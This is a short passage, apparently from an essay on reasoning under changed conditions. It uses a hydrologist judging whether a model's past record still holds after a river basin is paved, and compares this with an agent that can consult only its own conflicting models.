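A stronger reply is that somebody has to notice when a local rule no longer applies. In the river basin that a city paved over, a hydrologist has to decide whether a model's past record still counts. This is the original problem again, because the hydrologist must weigh a coarse summary of past success against a detailed account of what has changed. A hydrologist can ask a colleague or install another gauge, but an agent in an unfamiliar situation may have only its own conflicting models to consult.
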